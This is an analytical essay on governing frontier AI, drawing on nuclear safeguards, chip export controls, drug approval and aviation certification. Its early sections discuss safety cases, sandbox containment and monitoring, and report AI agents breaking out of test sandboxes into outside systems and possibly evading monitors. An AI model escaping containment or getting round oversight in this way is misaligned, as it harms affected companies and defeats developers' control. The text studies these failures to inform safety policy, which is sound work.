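The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. One of his cases is the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968. Its crew had been watching an early-warning radar station so that commanders would know if a Soviet attack had destroyed the station. If the crash had set off one of the bombs, commanders might have concluded that the attack had begun, so the extra safeguard could have caused the false alarm it was meant to prevent.

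Unlike the Berkeley group's organisations, AI developers also lack a technology that changes slowly and that their staff know thoroughly. Even AISI, which specialises in testing dangerous models, admits that it accepted open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Good management can shorten the delay between a new capability and the right precaution, but probably cannot remove it while new models arrive every few months.

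For AI, Perrow's theory implies that some systems should never have certain kinds of access, because no number of extra safety layers would make that access safe. The Berkeley work implies that a company could safely grant more access as it improved its reporting, training and authority to stop work. Both are reasons to loosen the coupling where possible, for example by making an agent wait for a person's approval before it acts outside its sandbox. Waiting slows the agent down, and speed is a large part of what makes agents useful.

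### What a safety case would have to contain

A developer can set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how they should work for frontier AI. The paper defines a safety case as an argument about a system in a given context, so even a sound case for ChatGPT would not have covered the July tests, which OpenAI ran without ChatGPT's safeguards.

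Developers used to be able to argue easily that their models were safe. In an earlier account of its plans, AISI wrote that existing models were not capable enough to cause an irreversible loss of human control, so developers needed only capability tests as evidence. A developer whose agents can break into other companies' systems has to argue instead that its safeguards will work.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three main parts:

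- Alignment: the developer cleans up its training tasks and penalises cheating, so that training does not reward it. Automated graders do not see a model's reasoning, because a model that earned marks for its reasoning might learn to disguise it.
- Containment: the developer uses its own models to attack the sandboxes and every service that a model could touch during training, and fixes what they find.
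- Monitoring: software watches the run live, can pause it automatically and alerts a person. The developer keeps the records in storage that nobody can alter.

Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases, and that the July incident had shown why nobody should rely on sandboxes alone.

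OpenAI has asked outsiders, including Apollo Research, to check part of the argument. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not encourage a model to subvert its developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

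A reactor engineer would want to turn these claims into a number:

chance of harm in one run = t × c × m

Here t is the chance that a model attempts something dangerous, c is the chance that containment fails during such an attempt, and m is the chance that monitors and staff then fail to stop the model in time. Nobody can yet estimate any of the three with confidence.

Tests give some evidence about a system's safety, but Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a problem can be too rare to show up in tests and still common enough to occur in use. Even thousands of tests that find no problem don't rule this out, and the same is true of tests for whether a model will help with bioweapons.

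To estimate c, an analyst needs a list of the ways containment can fail, but in July the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. The estimate of m has to cover cases where containment has already failed. Those cases will tend to involve the most capable and persistent agents, so a monitor's average performance across ordinary runs is too optimistic. The reactor calculation has similar gaps, especially for human error, but new AI models can be better than their predecessors at getting past safeguards, which is not true of new pumps.

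OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. They can be worth writing even without the numbers. A developer that had to name the services its barriers depended on might have noticed that two of them relied on the same package service. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from this kind of clearer thinking. The same discussion includes a warning that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. This is a particular danger when the reviewers are managers at the company that wants to continue the run.

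### Engineering against an opponent

Security engineers seldom try to calculate such probabilities, because an intelligent attacker picks the weakest point. In 1995 the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham described designing secure systems as "programming Satan's computer", a machine that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Nuclear regulators also treat sabotage differently from breakdowns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and any help from inside, and then sends a mock attack force to test the guards.

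Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior". A genie in a story grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended, without necessarily meaning harm. A security engineer would plan for this behavior much as for a dishonest employee. Both require least privilege and safeguards that work even if the agent knows how they operate. OpenAI already does some of this, and now continually repeats the break-out exercise from its September pause.

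Safety engineering can help with an AI that acts by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that methods from computer security apply to it, and those methods would have prevented much of what went wrong in July. But they are not guaranteed to keep every attacker out. Security engineers try to make an attack more trouble than it is worth, and rely on police, backups and repairs to deal with the attacks that succeed. The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent, and repairs help only if people survive the breach and remain in charge.

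A mock attack also gives evidence only about attackers not much better than the mock attackers. OpenAI can test its sandboxes against its strongest current model and get reasonable evidence about a slightly stronger successor. But no existing team could attack a sandbox as well as a superintelligence could. Once a superintelligence existed, its makers could ask it to attack its own sandbox, but they could not tell whether it had really tried.

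## Can AI development be controlled as uranium is?

If nobody can test whether a sandbox would hold a superintelligence, governments could instead limit who can get what is needed to build a superintelligence. They have done roughly this with nuclear weapons for decades. The basic physics of a bomb is public, but nobody can build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so governments control the material. In AI, the best candidate for similar control is the advanced chip.

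### How inspectors account for bomb material

Uranium ore is fairly common, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel containing 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb designer wants about 90%. To reach that level, a country needs thousands of centrifuges, precisely built machines that spin uranium gas to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb, forms inside reactor fuel, and a country has to extract it chemically after the fuel has become intensely radioactive. Large enrichment and extraction plants are hard to hide. Klyman and Piliero add that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross borders.

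The job of checking falls to the IAEA, which dates from 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) recounts. Besides promoting civilian nuclear technology, the agency inspects power plants and research reactors in countries without nuclear weapons. Its inspectors work much like auditors. They examine the operator's records, measure the material themselves and calculate:

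missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. If a store holds 100 kilograms of plutonium and the measurements are accurate to 1%, inspectors will notice the loss of 8 kilograms. But a large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kilograms a year, and 1% of that is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. At such plants the inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

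The accounts cover only what a government declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed inspections of its declared material while running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement, under which governments can give inspectors access to more places. Even so, inspectors cannot stop a diversion, only make it likely that other governments will find out before a bomb is finished.

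### Why the first plan failed and a later treaty held

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. Some American officials at first expected their country to remain the only one with the bomb for the foreseeable future, but the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

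The most detailed American plan for avoiding an arms race was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own all the fissionable raw material in the world and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power plants under licence. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that no country would be far ahead of the others if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment.

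Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN in June 1946, changed it in ways that made it harder for Moscow to accept. No country would have a veto on atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn Soviet secrets early on while giving up little, and could abandon the process with little loss. Days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with the United States destroying its bombs within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

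In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. According to the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, negotiations lasted until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning there were more than enough causes for it. The two governments distrusted each other, had incompatible aims around the world and, by the middle of 1946, were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, in a study that Hatz summarises, put most weight on fairness. Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will reject any AI agreement that seems to do the same.

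The order of steps could cause the same trouble with AI. Suppose an agreement began with a count of every advanced chip. China would have to reveal how much computing power it had, including any chips it had obtained in breach of American export controls. The United States would keep its lead during the count and could then leave the agreement.

The second attempt had narrower aims. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected others to follow as the cost fell. Such prospects alarmed the United States and the Soviet Union, which tacitly cooperated to prevent them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The five countries that had already tested bombs kept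 them but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Neither could then hope for a monopoly, and both stood to lose if more countries got the bomb. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against explaining the treaty simply by the shock of Hiroshima. The dates support the warning, since talks failed in 1946, when the memory was fresh, and the treaty came 22 years later. A disaster caused by AI might therefore be neither enough to produce a treaty nor necessary for one.

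*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), another RAND study, counts ten countries that have obtained nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which gave them up. Of McNamara's eight, only China, India, Israel and South Africa built them. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, South Africa joined after dismantling its warheads, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. No country has tested its first bomb while a member. This record somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because a country determined to have a bomb could stay out or leave. The Belfer Center also says the treaty is under strain as China and North Korea enlarge their arsenals and Russia makes nuclear threats.

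The United States and China might reach a similar agreement on AI once each had systems that the other feared. But the nuclear powers had more than two decades to reach that point, and the two superpowers' stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a lasting advantage, there would be no period of mutual vulnerability in which to negotiate. Zaidi and Dafoe saw some grounds for hope in 2021, because they thought today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946 and have less incompatible economic systems.

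### Chips and uranium, property by property

The case for treating chips as the uranium of AI starts with how few companies make the most advanced ones. Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison, but they describe a highly concentrated supply. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates the design. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists the number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines among the main limits on the AI race. Uranium enrichment is less concentrated, since more than a dozen countries have done it.

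But TSMC's position rests on skill and investment, and rivals can acquire both. Horowitz and Kahn expect that Chinese companies may eventually match it, especially since export controls give them a reason to try. They argue that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. On that view, chip controls work only until competitors catch up.

Chip factories and the largest data centres are easy to spot, but chips in transit are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling matters less for chips than for uranium, though, because of the quantities involved. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium metal takes up about 1.3 litres, so one theft could supply a bomb. A frontier training run would need tens of thousands of smuggled chips, with the power and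 cooling to run them.

Inspectors could limit chips much as they do uranium. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047, would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days, or about 8,000 for a year. A government that knew how many chips a rival owned could estimate the largest run the rival could complete in a given time.

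AI chips would be harder to inspect than uranium. Uranium taken from a plant leaves a shortfall that inspectors can look for, but a chip can serve customers one week and train a secret model the next without moving. Inspectors would therefore have to account for hours of use as well as numbers of chips. They would need records of what each data centre was computing, and those records would contain the company's commercial secrets and possibly the government's military ones.

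Civilian demand is much greater for chips than for uranium. Civilian reactors can run without bomb-grade uranium, so the United States has been able to reach civil nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. AI companies have no equivalent of harmless reactor fuel to offer, because the chips that run a customer-service program can also help train a dangerous model. Chip sellers also lose a great deal of money by refusing to sell. Klyman and Piliero note that Nvidia repeatedly got around American controls on semiconductor exports.

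The largest difference between AI and uranium is that AI can be copied. Someone who steals the design of a bomb still has to find the uranium, while someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Vermeer concludes from nuclear history that governments control physical assets far better than knowledge, and that a leaked secret cannot be recovered. A leaked model is worse in this respect than leaked knowledge, because the thief can use it without understanding it.

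Chips would still limit what the thief could do. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and one copy may be enough for a terrorist seeking advice. But running the 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would take a large data centre. So controlling chips offers some protection against an automated research programme even after a theft, but much less against misuse by a small group.

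Supporters of chip controls have also tried to offer countries something in return for cooperating. Hatz describes O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, under which participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than the Baruch Plan, because it rewards countries for joining. It also has the treaty's main weakness, that a group of advanced countries decides who counts as responsible.

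### A threshold that loses force

Better designs have reduced the amount of fissile material a bomb needs, but physics sets a minimum. There is no known minimum close to current levels for the computing power AI needs. Developers keep reaching the same results with less of it by improving training methods, data and model designs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement each year.

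Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and efficiency triples every year. After three years, training a model with the same capability takes 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27, as many operations. The table uses the chip from the earlier example, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
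| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | $46 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | $15 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $5 million |

A law that still applied only above 10^26 operations would not cover the model in the last row, which falls below that threshold by a factor of 27 but can do everything the first model could. Chips are also improving, and Ferguson suggests that the computing power a dollar buys may double every 12 to 16 months, which would cut the final bill to about $1 million or less. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, however. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the saving after three years could be anywhere from sixfold to nearly 150-fold.

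Uranium enrichment has already gone through one efficiency improvement of this kind. Early plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers and used a great deal of electricity. Centrifuges need about a fiftieth as much, so a plant can be smaller and easier to hide. A Pakistani metallurgist, A. Q. Khan, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nonproliferation became harder but did not collapse, partly because inspectors had decades to adapt, whereas AI inspectors would face a change of similar size every few years.

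A company with a very large cluster gets the same improvements in efficiency and can use them to train a better model instead of a cheaper one, so the table does not show that small groups will overtake the leaders. If superintelligence needs more computing power than anyone has used so far, the first attempt will probably take place in a huge data centre full of chips from a few suppliers. A government could find and inspect such a project. The forecast is least reliable if AI takes over AI research, since efficiency might then improve much faster than threefold a year.

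A threshold can therefore either rise with the frontier, so that it always covers the few largest training runs, or fall by two thirds each year, so that it keeps covering models able to help with, say, a biological weapon. The rising threshold suits a government worried that the most capable system will escape control. The falling one would apply after three years to anyone with 1,200 of today's chips, and after six years to anyone with about 44, so the regulator would then be inspecting universities and medium-sized firms.

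Vermeer thinks parts of nuclear governance may be useful if AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he considers genetic engineering a better precedent. Judging by the arithmetic, a single capability can move from the first case to the second within a few years.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a chokepoint

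Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that nuclear nonproliferation needed inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. The core methods of AI are widely known, so they think restrictions would cause only months of delay. They call chip export controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, but say the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

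The record of open-weight models suggests that AI is harder to control than uranium. Epoch estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models lag about four months behind the frontier. If that holds for dangerous capabilities, a government that discovers one in a closed model has roughly four months before anybody can download something similar. The average lag may not apply to every skill, and the true delay could be longer because some companies keep their best models to themselves for a while.

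Yet the short lag is weak evidence that chips don't matter. If efficiency triples every year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power should need about four years to match the leader's present model. A lag of four months suggests that the developers of the best open-weight models have much more computing power than that, or that they learn a great deal from the leaders' published methods and their models' outputs. Chip controls can also cover the big clusters that some of these developers use. Governments have mostly chosen not to stop the release of open-weight models, so the lag does not show what would happen if they tried.

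Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case against trying to control AI as uranium is controlled. To make nonproliferation work, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then outside access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters where they would stop. They also call the approach brittle, because one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the harm would be greater if society had neglected resilience in the meantime. They expect similar demands for each new digital technology, whereas governments did not have to rebuild nuclear nonproliferation every few years.

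Someone whose main fear is loss of control can limit inspections to the largest training runs and leave everything behind the frontier alone. This would give up on using chip controls to prevent misuse of older models, where Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest. It would also only delay superintelligence. If building it would take 10^28 operations with today's methods, and methods became three times as efficient each year, it would take 10^26 in a little over four years. As Horowitz and Kahn say of export controls, the controlling country then has to decide what to do with the extra time.

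### Germs and codes

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectorate, and germ weapons don't depend on a scarce material, like enriched uranium, that can be controlled. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention, then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

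Tracking material, the method that works for uranium, would not reliably catch a biological weapons programme. Bacteria that divide once an hour can multiply more than 16 million-fold in a day if they have enough food, so a missing gram means very little, and the same steel tanks can grow anthrax or make vaccines. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection scheme for biological weapons, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. AI models present similar problems, since people can easily copy them onto ordinary equipment that has legitimate uses.

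Suspicion made Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention worse. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could prove that it was complying. Two governments that agreed not to build superintelligence, but could not check each other's data centres, might well each conclude that the other was cheating. Yet most countries seem to have kept the convention, probably because germs are slow, unpredictable weapons that can infect the army using them.

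Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, is a closer parallel in one way, because the product is software. Vermeer presents its history as a warning. Until the 1970s, strong encryption was almost entirely a government activity. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding of such research and warned engineers that a conference might break arms-export law. After protests and congressional hearings, it instead began talks with universities in 1979, which led to a compromise on limited security reviews.

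That consensus did not last. For the next two decades, the government classed encryption products as munitions and barred the export of strong ones unless the authorities could obtain a key. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption, and protesters printed the code of one algorithm on a T-shirt. In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and within a few years court cases and new policies had largely ended the controls.

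Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption. But motivated users, the ones the government worried about most, still obtained it, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The controls also led engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into common standards, which left security holes that remained after the controls ended. Researchers found related flaws in a radio system for emergency services as late as 2023.

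A frontier AI model is too large to print on a T-shirt, as encryption code was, and a small group could not recreate one from a textbook. While a company keeps the model on its own computers, a government has something to guard, which it never had with encryption. Once the company releases the parameters, that advantage disappears. The danger may also be much greater than with encryption, as Vermeer acknowledges, and a government might reasonably accept greater sacrifices to prevent a pandemic than to preserve wiretaps. But it would still have to keep the industry's consent, which the NSA failed to do after winning it in 1979.

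Voluntary agreement has sometimes been enough to control risky research. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that new methods of combining DNA from different organisms might create cancer-causing microbes. They suspended some experiments, and at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. The researchers were few and shared a view of the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development in 2023, companies ignored it, including some whose leaders had signed the call. Vermeer doubts that such a pause can work unless the people doing the research agree on the danger.

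### A ban that has held

Governments have kept at least one weapon off the battlefield without a chokepoint or inspectors. In 1995 they agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had been developing them, and China had just offered one for sale. The United States cancelled its programme that year. More than 100 countries have since joined the protocol, including the United States, China and Russia, and nobody has documented large-scale use of the weapons.

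Armies gave up very little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and the protocol still allows lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people. Blinding also horrified soldiers, who could imagine it happening to them. The ban came before any army depended on the weapon or any large industry produced it. Violations would be fairly easy to detect, since doctors would see soldiers with burned retinas. The line between permitted and banned uses is not always clear, however. In 2018 the Pentagon accused China of pointing lasers at American aircraft near Djibouti and said that two airmen had suffered minor eye injuries.

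A ban on superintelligence would resemble the protocol on blinding lasers in some ways. It would come before anyone had the system, and a narrow version would leave most AI untouched, as the protocol leaves most lasers. But a large AI industry already exists, and a secret training run causes no injuries that doctors could identify as evidence of a violation. The biggest difference is in what governments think they would be giving up. Leaders could give up superintelligence almost as easily as blinding lasers if they believed it would escape the control of whoever built it. If they expected to keep control, they would see it as a decisive advantage and want to verify how many AI chips their rival had before agreeing to a ban.

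## What approval rules did for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power

A ban on superintelligence would need rival governments to agree, but any government can require approval before release within its own borders. The United States has done so for aircraft since the 1920s, for medicines since 1938 and for civilian reactors since 1954. These records are long enough to show how safety and costs changed, although it is often hard to tell how much the rules contributed to either change.

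### The elixir of 1937

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that people had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, because the law did not require safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

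The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the bottles only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to take it.

Massengill had strong commercial reasons not to poison its customers, but nobody there had checked whether the drug was toxic. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 therefore required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. However, a company could still start selling without explicit approval if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

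### What happened with thalidomide

In Shapira's debate, Tegmark said that thalidomide had caused "over a hundred thousand American babies" to be born without arms or legs. The usual figure for the whole world is about a tenth of that. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts it at over 10,000 children with severe birth defects, plus an unknown number of miscarriages and stillbirths. The FDA officially counted 17 American cases. The true number was higher, and the writer Jennifer Vanderbes has found about 100 American survivors still living, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*.

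The American toll was much lower because thalidomide never went on sale in the United States. Companies distributed it in 46 countries, and the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in America in 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. As a student she had helped study the poison in the 1937 elixir. She found Merrell's evidence more anecdotal than clinical. She also worried about reports of nerve damage in patients, and later about possible effects in pregnancy. Each time she told Merrell its application was incomplete, the 60-day period started again. She was still waiting for proper evidence when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961.

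The true story of thalidomide supports Tegmark's case for approval before release better than his own version does. If the drug had harmed 100,000 American babies, the approval law of 1938 would have failed. In fact, an official named Kelsey used the law to keep out the drug, which harmed thousands of children in West Germany. The law put the burden of proof on the company, so she did not have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, and nobody had to list missing limbs as a forbidden harm in advance.

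Merrell's conduct also weakens the argument that companies can judge such risks for themselves. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that the company heard about the German withdrawal on 29 November and told Kelsey the next day, but kept its American application open for another three months. It had given the drug to more than 1,200 American doctors and wrote to 37 of them. Ball doubts that an AI company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. He may be right, since executives would be in danger themselves, but Merrell's managers had strong evidence of terrible harm and treated it as a possible coincidence.

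Other parts of the story give Tegmark's argument less support. The Americans whom Merrell's pills harmed took them before approval, in what the company called clinical trials. Nearly 20,000 patients received the drug this way, 624 of them while pregnant, and more than a third of the doctors whom the FDA interviewed had made no effort to contact their patients again. The law controlled sales but barely regulated testing, and it was during testing that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

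Kelsey's decision also depended on her persistence. Helen Taussig, the cardiologist who investigated the disaster in Europe, argued that thalidomide could have passed under American law at the time. Standard animal tests might not have stopped it either, because mice are less sensitive to it than rabbits or primates. After the disaster, regulators began to require tests on several species.

Doctors now prescribe thalidomide for leprosy and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under schemes that make sure patients are not pregnant. In Brazil, some leprosy patients have shared their pills, and more children have been born with the same defects.

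### The drugs that never arrived

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the main changes. Companies now had to wait for the agency's approval, however long that took, and prove in well-controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. Volunteers had to give informed consent. Regulations the following year required companies to show the FDA why a drug seemed safe before giving it to anyone, which closed the loophole that Merrell had used.

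The best-known critic, the economist Sam Peltzman, pointed out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the FDA had stopped thalidomide under the old law, whereas the new law's requirement to prove effectiveness was meant to save people from wasting money. He then tried to measure what the new law cost. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

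Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, based on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. His model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. That calculation left out safety, so it cannot show whether the amendments as a whole were worth having.

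Other researchers disputed how much of the decline the law had caused. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, and numbers fell abroad too. The FDA blamed a shortage of promising research. Peltzman partly answered these objections. He used a model to attribute the earlier fall to market conditions, and America went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71. A shortage of promising research would presumably have affected Britain too. But some of the missing drugs reached America later, so the harm to patients who needed them was a delay.

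The FDA reviewed about 3,400 drug products that it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. So the drop in new drugs did not mean an equal drop in useful ones.

Approval does not require long reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* reports a median review time of 200 days in America and 426 in Europe for cancer drugs approved between 2010 and 2019. But the trials that come before the review still take years, and hiring more reviewers cannot shorten them.

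The harm from delaying approval is easiest to see in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic study, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Normally the victims of delay are harder to identify. Newspapers printed photographs of children injured by thalidomide, but a patient who dies two years before a drug reaches the market may never learn that it existed. An official therefore risks more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one.

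No second disaster like thalidomide has occurred, but regulators have still approved some dangerous drugs. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later because it increased the risk of heart attacks. By one estimate, it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Trials are often too small or too short to detect such effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 volunteers has about a 74% chance of missing it.

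### How flying became safe

Early commercial flying was so dangerous that the industry asked the federal government to regulate it, believing that few people would board a plane otherwise. More than 30 pilots died flying the mail for the US Post Office between 1918 and 1927. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Congress strengthened the system after later crashes, including a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 that killed 128 people.

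An aircraft manufacturer must now obtain a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the safety rules, and a production certificate, which confirms that the factory can keep building to that design. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate. In Shapira's debate, Ball said that a supplier of turbine blades may face rules about how information flows through its business and who is responsible for risk.

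Airliners must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and engineers aim to keep the chance of any catastrophic failure below about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can check that figure directly, because one plane would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, much as they do for reactors.

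Many of those failure rates come from independent accident investigations. After two British Comet jets broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal cracked at the corner of an opening. They published the result, and rival manufacturers used it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot write rules, so it has none of its own to defend. The outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents after the July break-in had six days and no legal power to demand more.

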